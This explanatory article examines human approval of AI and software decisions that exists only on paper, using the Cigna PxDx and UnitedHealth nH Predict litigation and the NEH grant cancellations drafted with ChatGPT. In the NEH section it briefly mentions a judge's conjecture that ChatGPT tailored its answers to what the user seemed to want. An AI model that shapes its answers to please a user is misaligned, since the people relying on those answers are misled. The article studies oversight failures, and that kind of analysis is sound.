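# Human approval of AI decisions that exists only on paper, and who is liable for it

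## What an approval gate is and how it becomes a formality

Organisations that use AI systems to make or support decisions often require a person to approve each recommendation before it takes effect. The approver is there to catch the system's mistakes and answer for the result. How well this works depends on the conditions under which the approver works.

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office has four hours to clear 240 recommendations from an AI system. For each claim, her screen shows a short summary, a risk score and a recommendation to pay or deny. Reading a full file takes about ten minutes. She can accept a recommendation by pressing a button, but to reject one she has to write a justification and wait for her manager to accept it. At the end of the four hours she has approved 238 recommendations and changed two, and the office records all 240 as decisions made by a human.

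Her button is an approval gate, a point in a process where a named person or body must agree before a decision takes effect. Her approvals may amount to nominal review, which is human approval that is recorded but could not change the outcome, or in practice does not. Compliance theatre is a broader term for controls that an organisation maintains to appear compliant but that do not improve the decisions they cover. Here the organisation is the deployer, which uses the AI system, rather than the developer, which built it.

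Nominal review can arise without anyone intending it, although the terms "compliance theatre" and the newer "humanwashing" both suggest a motive. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) models the word on "greenwashing" and applies it to language that makes a system sound safe because there is a "human in the loop", without explaining what the human does or whether it has any effect.

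### Approving and supervising

The phrase "human in the loop" also covers two different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate them by asking what would happen without the person. At a gate nothing would happen, because the process cannot produce an effective decision until someone agrees. A supervisor stands outside a process that runs by default and can stop or alter its output, a position they compare to a switch. On the scale of automation levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the two are adjacent: at level five the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux regard that step as a change in kind. If the caseworker goes home sick, a gate holds every claim until she returns, while a veto window lets every recommendation through.

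An approval gate ensures that a person approves each decision, but not that she judges the claim on its merits, so it may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Someone who presses "approve" 240 times without judging anything is still necessary to the process, but Baum and Laux conclude that she is not overseeing it. In their view, a well-prepared supervisor who can intervene may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. One person can be both approver and supervisor, though she is then checking a process she is part of.

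### Five ways a gate empties out

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. It is a perspective article based on earlier research and does not estimate how common the problem is, so it is more useful for identifying where gates fail than for judging how often they do.

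The plainest failure is when the reviewer has too many cases for the time available. The caseworker has 240 minutes for 240 claims, and a full file takes ten minutes to read. She can read at most 24 files, and only if she spends no time on the other 216. If she divides her time evenly, each claim gets one minute, enough for the summary and little else. More skill or good will would not help much. The deployer can shorten the queue or add reviewers, but a deployer that bought the system to save staff time has a reason to do neither.

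More time does not help a reviewer who cannot see the underlying file. She can check the recommendation against the summary, but if the system wrote both, they will agree even when the summary is wrong. Polished presentation makes this worse. Kasneci and Kasneci describe weakly supported outputs that lose their original uncertainty as they are turned into finished documents, and citations that lend authority to a conclusion the cited passages do not support. A reviewer needs the sources to notice either problem.

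Some reviewers can see that a recommendation is wrong but have no authority to refuse it. A manager may reverse every refusal, or their job may be only to confirm that the paperwork is complete. Their signature then means much less than the record suggests. Kasneci and Kasneci propose examining past cases to find out whether reviewers could actually change outcomes, which an organisation chart does not show.

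Reviewers who have the authority to overrule the system still face pressure to agree with it. In the example, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing requires a written justification and a wait. Blame can also favour agreement, because a reviewer who approves a bad recommendation shares the blame with the system, while one who overrules a good recommendation bears it alone. Kasneci and Kasneci write that review can become confirmation under organisational pressure, so they want organisations to protect reviewers who disagree and to design screens that make verifying an output easier than accepting it.

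Even a reviewer with time, the file, the authority and a tolerant employer may add little if she sees the system's answer before forming her own. A second opinion is valuable largely because its errors are independent of those of the first. Baum and Laux distinguish judgement that a person forms alongside a system from judgement that she forms through it, and their test is whether she could in principle have reached the same view by independent means. A radiologist who examines the scan and the patient's history, as well as the abnormalities the software flagged, meets the test. A more troubling example is an intensive-care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She still depends on the system even when she overrides it. Reading one recommendation first influences a reviewer far less than that,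 but Baum and Laux treat the distinction as a matter of degree, and the caseworker reads 240 recommendations in a morning.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. It is a problem with the reviewer's judgment, so it needs a different remedy from problems with the job, such as a quota or a missing file. A warning about bias does not help someone who has one minute per claim. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how excessive reliance can build up. When a system is usually right, quick acceptance usually works, so reliance grows with each uneventful day, and severe errors may be too rare to correct it. They call the growing gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt". In the studies they review, users often accepted incorrect recommendations, and explanations from the system did not reliably prevent this.

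An approval gate that worked at first can also become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach gives the example of a tool that a company introduces to support decisions but that ends up determining them, because people defer to its output and the reviewer signs without real review. In other cases, a company adopts a model to summarise documents and ends up using it to rank or screen them. A supplier's routine update can also change a system's behaviour without triggering a new review. The original approval stays on file, even though the system may no longer do what the approvers examined.

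### Why organisations keep gates that do little

Organisations often neither repair nor abolish such a gate, and sociologists had explained why well before the present AI systems existed. Meyer and Rowan (1977) observe in *Institutionalized Organizations* that society comes to regard certain offices and procedures as the proper way to run things, a view reinforced by public opinion, professional training and the courts' ideas of negligence. An organisation that adopts these structures gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve its work. The structures then get in the way of the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly. Organisations usually respond by "decoupling", which means that they keep the formal structure, let daily activity follow practical needs, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap.

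Meyer and Rowan wrote about schools and hospitals, so applying their account to AI approvals is an analogy. They expected decoupling where outsiders find the product hard to evaluate. Customers and governments, for example, can inspect and discredit a car more easily than a high-school graduate. A decision to deny a benefit is also hard to evaluate, because an error may come to light only if the claimant appeals. Decoupling does not require bad faith in their account. Staff and outside bodies assume that everyone is doing the job properly, and Meyer and Rowan say the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall.

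Anti-discrimination law in the United States was vague about what employers had to do. Employers responded with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. These became standard, and lawyers and judges began to infer from their mere presence that no discrimination had occurred. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) calls this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations subject to a law end up shaping what counts as obeying it. In a random sample of 1,024 federal employment opinions from 1965 to 1999, judges' deference to such procedures and policies increased over time.

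Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data to study which side won. They counted a judge as deferring when the opinion treated a structure as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong signs that it was not. They illustrate this with *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), in which the employer's policy required an employee to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the defect but still relied on the policy in ruling for the employer.

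In their regression, each additional structure to which a judge deferred was associated with a coefficient of −1.10 on the log-odds that the employee won at least something, which means the odds fell to about 0.33 times what they would otherwise have been. For each structure the judge had examined and found adequate, the coefficient was −1.19, a multiplier of about 0.30. An unexamined policy was thus associated with nearly as large a benefit to the employer as one found adequate. Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions cannot show whether the deference or the decision to rule for the employer came first. They doubt that judges were merely justifying conclusions they had already reached, partly because the association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

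Kimberly Krawiec, a legal scholar, puts more weight on incentives. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she points out that American law in many fields reduces the liability of organisations with "effective" internal compliance programmes. Firms can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, and courts struggle to judge afterwards whether it was really effective. A firm that profits from misconduct can therefore buy protection without changing its behaviour, while honest firms pay for extra structures because going without them has become dangerous. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, an effective programme could cut a fine by up to 60 per cent. Only two organisations obtained that reduction between 1994 and 2001, yet 53 per cent of ethics officers in a survey said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's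 commitment to ethics.

There was little evidence that these programmes prevented misconduct. Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the structures the guidelines recommend, and none detected a deterrent effect. In one, firms with these structures had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. Its researchers speculated that firms were using the programmes as cover, although firms already in trouble may also have had more reason to build them. Krawiec did not think compliance structures were inherently bad, and she assumed that most managers sincerely wanted to prevent violations.

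Wilson and colleagues cite a similar warning from Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. On that view, an approval gate that exists only on paper not only wastes money but also helps a flawed system gain acceptance.

### The case that empty controls can gain force

On a rival view, a control adopted for show can become effective later. Sociological research on "coupling" or "recoupling", including work by Tilcsik and by Hallett in 2010, describes employees who receive a purely symbolic mandate and try to fulfil it anyway, until the organisation carries out the policy. Meyer and Rowan also allowed for this, noting that people who commit themselves to a ceremonial structure work behind the scenes to make things turn out right. An approval gate gives such people a starting point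 because it names a person and leaves a record that a claimant or auditor can later cite.

Edelman's side of the argument does not rule this out. Krieger and colleagues report earlier findings that agreements holding employers accountable for concrete goals increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. When judges in their sample examined a structure and found it inadequate, employees were far more likely to win. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book *Working Law*, lists the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective as a question for future research. Given the findings on goals and judicial scrutiny, outside inspection is plausibly one of those conditions. If so, nobody can tell from an approval gate's design alone whether it is a formality, and that may change from one year to the next.

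Two questions therefore apply to every approval gate, and the first is whether the approval changed decisions. The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers change. For the caseworker, it is two in 240, or 0.8 per cent. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a low override rate is as consistent with an excellent system as with a ceremonial review. A seeded-error test, which places known wrong recommendations in the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch, can help tell the two apart.

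Courts and regulators may accept an approval that changed nothing as proof of care, as the judges Edelman studied did with grievance procedures, or they may hold the person who signed responsible. Under EU and UK data protection law, they can also classify the outcome as a solely automated decision despite the signature, meaning one taken without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful only if the person has real influence over the result.

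## Health insurance denials and the doctors who sign them

Many American states forbid a health insurer to refuse a claim on medical grounds until one of its own doctors, whom insurers call medical directors, has reviewed it. Regulators expect these doctors to read the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their own expertise. Two proposed class actions, one against Cigna and the other against UnitedHealth, depend on whether people or software made the decisions at this review stage.

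### How PxDx works

The name of Cigna's PxDx system is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica, which investigated the system in 2023 with the news organisation The Capitol Forum, traced it to Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to look for savings. Ordinarily, a nurse screened each claim and a medical director then reviewed it. Refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the bills, so Cigna paid smaller claims.

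Muney's team listed tests and treatments, along with the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. Software compares incoming claims with the list. If the treatment matches the diagnosis, Cigna can pay automatically. If it does not, the software marks the claim for refusal and passes it to a medical director, who signs refusals electronically in batches. The patient then gets a letter under that doctor's name saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

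Former Cigna employees said that the doctors signed without seeing patient records, and one doctor recalled clearing fifty claims in ten seconds. Muney also told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. On these accounts, PxDx doesn't need machine learning and is closer to a lookup table than to a modern AI system. The doctor's position still resembles that of the caseworker with 240 benefit claims, though the caseworker had more time for each claim (one minute).

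Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, one person could complete 300,000 reviews in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 25,000 hours, and Cigna would have needed about 70 doctors working full time on them for the two months. Five minutes is a modest allowance for opening a file and finding out why another doctor ordered a test, though it is not a legal standard.

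Few people did this work. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At the average pace, that would take about 40 hours. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

These figures cover only denials. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, and the records do not show how often doctors approved a claim listed for denial, so nobody can calculate an override rate from these records. However, two former doctors said the claims they received lacked even basic details such as the patient's gender. A doctor with so little information would have had few grounds for overruling the list.

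### Why a real review would have cost more than it saved

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. It was then paying every claim for the test without review. A company presentation estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test. If a conventional review had cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the estimated savings. For low-priced treatments like this one, the savings depended on the doctor not doing a conventional review.

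PxDx also depended on patients not appealing. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna in which Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a set of refused prior-authorisation requests (for approval before treatment), about 80 per cent of which were overturned. She wrote that if rates were similar in Cigna's commercial business, this would suggest that PxDx was making policyholders pay for care their insurance should cover. Her argument depends on that condition, and appealed refusals may not be typical, because people who appeal tend to have better cases than people who do not.

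Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna's internal appeal did include an individual review, so his case suggests that spending time on the file is not enough if the reviewer applies the same rule.

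Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not stop anyone receiving care. In its motion to dismiss the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2024) relied on Muney's explanation that the system cheaply identified claims the company was entitled to refuse.

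This defence has a reasonable argument behind it. If competent doctors write a good list, the list already contains their medical judgement, and applying it consistently may be fairer than having tired reviewers read thousands of files. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, also automatically blocks wrongly coded claims. But Medicare's system does not refuse payment on medical grounds, and a list of diagnoses cannot account for a condition that a doctor suspects but a test has yet to confirm. Anyone who makes this argument also concedes that the doctor who signs the letter did not make the judgement.

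### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, four months after the article. Several belonged to employer-sponsored health plans that Cigna administered, so ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, applied. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which of their claims could go forward. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law.

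The six plaintiffs' most obvious claim, that Cigna had wrongly refused them benefits, failed because none of them had identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to the treatment. Suzanne Kisting-Leung cited a Cigna coverage policy that described her type of ultrasound as medically necessary for certain patients, but Judge Drozd held that the policy was a guideline for deciding claims, not part of the plan. He allowed the plaintiffs to try again.

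A second claim concerned how Cigna had made the decisions. Under ERISA, a company that administers a plan has fiduciary duties to act in its members' interest and follow the plan's terms. The plaintiffs alleged that their plans promised a decision on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that a medical director had decided, because the complaint itself described doctors using PxDx to refuse claims.

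Judge Drozd rejected that reading, even assuming he owed Cigna's interpretation the greatest deference the law allows. Under Cigna's interpretation, an algorithm's decision satisfied the promise "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found this contrary to the plain language of the plan and an abuse of discretion. The wording mattered because it assigned a task to a specific person. If the plans had said only that Cigna would determine medical necessity, the patients would have needed another source for that duty.

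The plaintiffs relied on California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. They invoked it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices. Cigna again argued that its doctors approved or refused the claims. Judge Drozd answered that, on the facts alleged, the doctors could not even have overseen the algorithm in 1.2 seconds per request.

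Cigna also argued that ERISA displaced the state rule. ERISA overrides many state laws that affect employee plans, but not those that regulate insurance. Judge Drozd held that the California rule regulates insurance because it limits the bargains that insurers and customers can make. A Californian cannot accept review by software in return for a lower premium, so on this reasoning the doctor's judgement is part of what the customer has bought.

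Kisting-Leung could not pursue either claim. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and that the files contained no such letter for her or two other plaintiffs. The three had no contrary evidence, so the judge found that Cigna had not used PxDx on their insurance claims. A patient who suspects that nobody read her file must therefore show which process the insurer used, and the insurer holds most of the records.

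According to the complaint, Randall Rentsch received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he learned of Cigna's practice only from the 2023 article. Judge Drozd dismissed his benefits and state-law claims because they were filed too late. The judge let his fiduciary claim proceed because its time limit depended on actual knowledge, and a passing mention in a letter did not clearly give Rentsch that knowledge. That left three plaintiffs with a fiduciary claim and two with a state-law claim.

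In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied sending Rentsch the 2016 letter and denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". It admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, a decision the patients say their plans reserved for a medical director. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients state their position more precisely than before, saying that physician reviewers used PxDx to refuse claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". Both sides agree that doctors took part, but they disagree about whether the doctors reviewed the claims.

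After the 2025 order, the patients still have to prove most of the facts. No court has found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, that they ignored patient files, or that the patients' plans covered the treatments. A flawed review also does not show that a particular refusal was wrong. If the patients win on the surviving legal claims, the most likely remedy is an order changing how Cigna handles insurance claims, which Judge Drozd said was available to them.

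The court had not ruled on those questions by late August 2026. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that eight or slightly fewer of its witnesses had testified in depositions shared with a parallel PxDx case in Connecticut. Two named plaintiffs remained, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. The parties proposed giving them until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

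### nH Predict and Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The patients suing UnitedHealth had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to traditional Medicare. They needed post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a serious illness or injury. A program called nH Predict estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate to decide how much to cover, whatever the treating doctor recommended, and that employees had to follow it or be fired.

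That allegation describes a different failure from the one at Cigna, where PxDx is said to have left doctors with neither the time nor the patient's file to review a claim. A UnitedHealth employee might have had both and still been unable to depart from the estimate. If so, the time reviewers spent on each case would reveal little, and what happened to employees who disagreed with the estimate would be more useful evidence.

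UnitedHealth disputes the account. In 2024 it denied using nH Predict at all, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). By 2026 it argued more narrowly that it had not used the tool before July 2019 and that the idea that the tool made coverage determinations was a "faulty premise". A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, had also denied that the tool made those determinations, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

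The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth knew the estimates were unreliable, because patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time. Like the figure in the letter to Cigna, that rate does not measure how many refusals were wrong overall, but it would still give an insurer good reason to check its reviewers' work.

Judge John Tunheim first had to decide whether he could hear the case, because Medicare requires patients to complete a four-level appeals process before they sue. None of the plaintiffs had completed it, but he excused them. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process, so that hardly anyone could complete it. Some had also suffered harm that a later payment could not repair, because patients who could not afford care during their appeals had gone without it. The complaint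 links some of the refusals to patients' deaths.

The judge then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare standards displace state law on the same subject. Those standards, which are meant to protect patients, already govern how a plan must decide what is medically necessary. To rule on whether UnitedHealth had acted unreasonably by relying on nH Predict, a court would have had to apply a second set of standards to the same decision. The patients therefore could not use state law to challenge the tool's use directly.

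The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions, and a court can compare that statement with what happened without setting any standard for Medicare plans. As in the Cigna case, the insurer's description of its process allowed the lawsuit to proceed. But UnitedHealth's wording is looser. A care coordinator who copied an estimate into a decision might count as clinical staff, and the court has not yet decided whether copying the estimate would fulfill the promise in the plan documents. Judge Drozd's reasoning about the button suggests that it would not, but a Minnesota court does not have to follow him.

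The later rulings concern evidence. UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of the case to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors for the named plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in her *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) gives the patients access to much of what they would need to show that a review was nominal.

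UnitedHealth must produce documents on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and on the savings UnitedHealth expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, the company behind the tool. It must also hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this care. The records go back to November 2017, before the tool came into use, so the patients can look for changes after it was introduced. UnitedHealth must also disclose who sits on its internal AI Review Board and what the board wrote about nH Predict. Magistrate Judge Elkins did not order the company to produce the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the tool, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims.

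She also cited a 2024 Senate investigation finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company introduced the contractor and the tool together, so the rate alone cannot separate their effects. Records of how managers treated staff who departed from the tool's estimate would be better evidence.

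Magistrate Judge Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer on 1 September 2026 to add a "filed-rate" defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The patients had opposed the amendment in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), arguing that it came more than a year late. The filed-rate doctrine bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The defence could limit what the patients recover even if they prove that the software made the coverage decisions.

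### What the newer rules demand of the reviewer

The California rule in the Cigna case specifies who may refuse care but not what that person must do first. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, fills much of that gap by requiring the physician or other licensed professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Software may assist, but it may not itself refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, or rely solely on data about groups of patients. The statute covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that a system like PxDx is not an algorithm.

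Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review any claim or prior-authorisation request before an insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Signing refusals in batches, as former Cigna doctors described, would be very hard to reconcile with that duty. A breach would be harder to show if the director opened each file and always agreed with the software, because the agreement might be sincere.

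For Medicare Advantage, the federal government finalised its rule in April 2023, before the UnitedHealth lawsuit, and applied it to coverage from January 2024. Under the rule, a plan must base its decision on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary before the plan issues it. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance that covers tools like nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it must reassess the patient before ending that care and may not rely on the prediction alone.

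These rules all direct the reviewer to consider the individual patient, but none sets a minimum time for the review. State insurance laws generally do not bind employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Judge Tunheim's ruling suggests that state rules on coverage decisions will not bind Medicare Advantage plans either. Patients in those plans depend largely on CMS to enforce the federal rule, unless the insurer has made a promise that they can enforce as a contract.

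CMS's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, raises the same problem. It brings prior authorisation to selected services in traditional Medicare, which had required little of it. Technology companies use AI to help screen the requests, and CMS has promised that a licensed clinician will make every decision that a request fails Medicare's coverage requirements. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a financial reason to want those clinicians to work quickly and agree with the software. To check CMS's promise, an outsider would need to know how long the clinicians spend on each request, what they read and how often they reject the software's recommendation. There is already a dispute over the pilot's records.

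## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT under an official's name

A case about American research grants has produced a finding about what the reviewers did, which neither insurance case has done yet. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. In April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million in total, received letters cancelling their grants. The letters carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald.

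Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several individual scholars sued. Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for them on 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* decided the case without a trial because she saw no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. Two men from another government body had chosen which grants to cancel, partly with ChatGPT, and McDonald had only let them use his name.

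### How the agency normally decides

Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to award grants, but with narrow exceptions the chair must hear from the National Council on the Humanities before approving or refusing one. The Council is made up mostly of private citizens with expertise in the field. Panels of specialists assess each application, and staff then make a recommendation, which the Council reviews. Adam Wolfson, an NEH official who has also served as acting chair, testified that chairs accepted the Council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time because they trusted the peer review.

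That figure alone does not show whether the chair's approval is a formality. The caseworker with 240 benefit claims also agreed with nearly everything put in front of her. The chair may add little to most applications, but specialists have read them before they reach him, and he is free to reject their advice. To judge an approval, it helps to know what the earlier reviewers read and what happened when the approver disagreed.

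The agency rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could think of only "a couple" of examples, and in those the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

### From staff ratings to a list of 1,477 grants

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "not applicable". McDonald testified that the purpose of the ratings was to identify candidates for cancellation, but a rating did not by itself cancel a grant.

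On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) met the agency's leaders. President Trump had set up DOGE within his executive office to cut spending. Fox and Cavanaugh were both in their twenties, and neither had experience of government, grant administration or judging humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

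Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer "Yes" or "No" and then explain, all in under 120 characters, or about 20 words. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

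ChatGPT was asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI, which is a very low bar. It answered yes for an edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome, on the grounds that it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Judge McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants. That is conjecture, and the wording of the question alone may explain many of the answers.

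Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings. DOGE's final lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, including 1,057 that it had labelled as DEI. The judge found that DOGE had targeted the other 420 or so because the Biden administration had awarded them. DOGE spared only about 40 grants from that period, many of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. On these figures, DOGE marked about 97 per cent of the grants on the two lists for cancellation.

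### Why nobody stopped the mistakes

The NEH's staff knew the most about the grants, but their judgement counted only when it favoured cancellation. A high rating could help put a grant on the list, while a rating of "not applicable" led Fox to search again for a reason to cancel it. Later reviewers could add to the staff's list, so staff clearance gave a grant little protection.

Fox and Cavanaugh had the power to spare a grant, but Cavanaugh testified that they did not read the applications or project websites that might have persuaded them to do so. They looked at each grant's description and size, and whether any money remained to be paid. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify any grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale.

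But more reading might not have changed every result. When lawyers later showed Fox some of the answers, he defended them. He agreed, for example, that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". His criterion was as much of a problem as his lack of information, because a diligent reviewer applying it would also have cancelled that grant.

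McDonald held the office that Congress had given authority over grants, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. He did notice that some of the rationales made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling grants whose rationales showed no DEI component, but added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

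The day before, Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested" in taking part. Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and described the message as a tactic to speed things up.

DOGE staff drafted the letters, and Fox sent them from an email account outside the agency. McDonald testified that he had not typed the "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom and that DOGE staff presumably had. One version, which did not mention DEI, told recipients that the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It also said the recipient's grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had made no findings about whether individual recipients had complied.

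McDonald nevertheless testified that he "was the final decider". This claim has some merit, because he allowed DOGE to use his name, and an official who accepts an adviser's list under pressure has still accepted it. He also testified that he understood the aim to be a "clean slate". Judge McMahon found his claim to be the final decider impossible to reconcile with the documents, and called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". McDonald could recommend that DOGE spare a grant but could not make it do so, and he could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. Two other NEH officials had told grant holders that DOGE had cancelled their awards.

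### What the court decided, and what it left open

The judge ruled against the government on three grounds. One was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, but NEH grants support what scholars and institutions want to say. The judge found that the government had discriminated by viewpoint when it cancelled grants because they seemed to express a DEI viewpoint, and by political association when it cancelled them because of their association with the Biden administration.

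The cancellations also violated the guarantee of equal protection that courts find in the Fifth Amendment. Judge McMahon found that DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria. In her clearest comparison, ChatGPT classified discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences as DEI but answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would discuss literature about war.

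Finally, DOGE had no statutory authority to cancel NEH grants. The government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". The plaintiffs could not have won on this third ground if McDonald, rather than DOGE, had made the decisions, so the judge had to determine what his signature meant.

She declared the cancellations unlawful, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from acting on them. The order covers a certified class of grant holders as well as the named plaintiffs. It does not require the government to pay the money immediately.

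The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. The judge answered that DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own "for constitutional purposes". Under this reasoning, a government body cannot shift responsibility to the software it uses, but there is no standard for how carefully a person must check the output.

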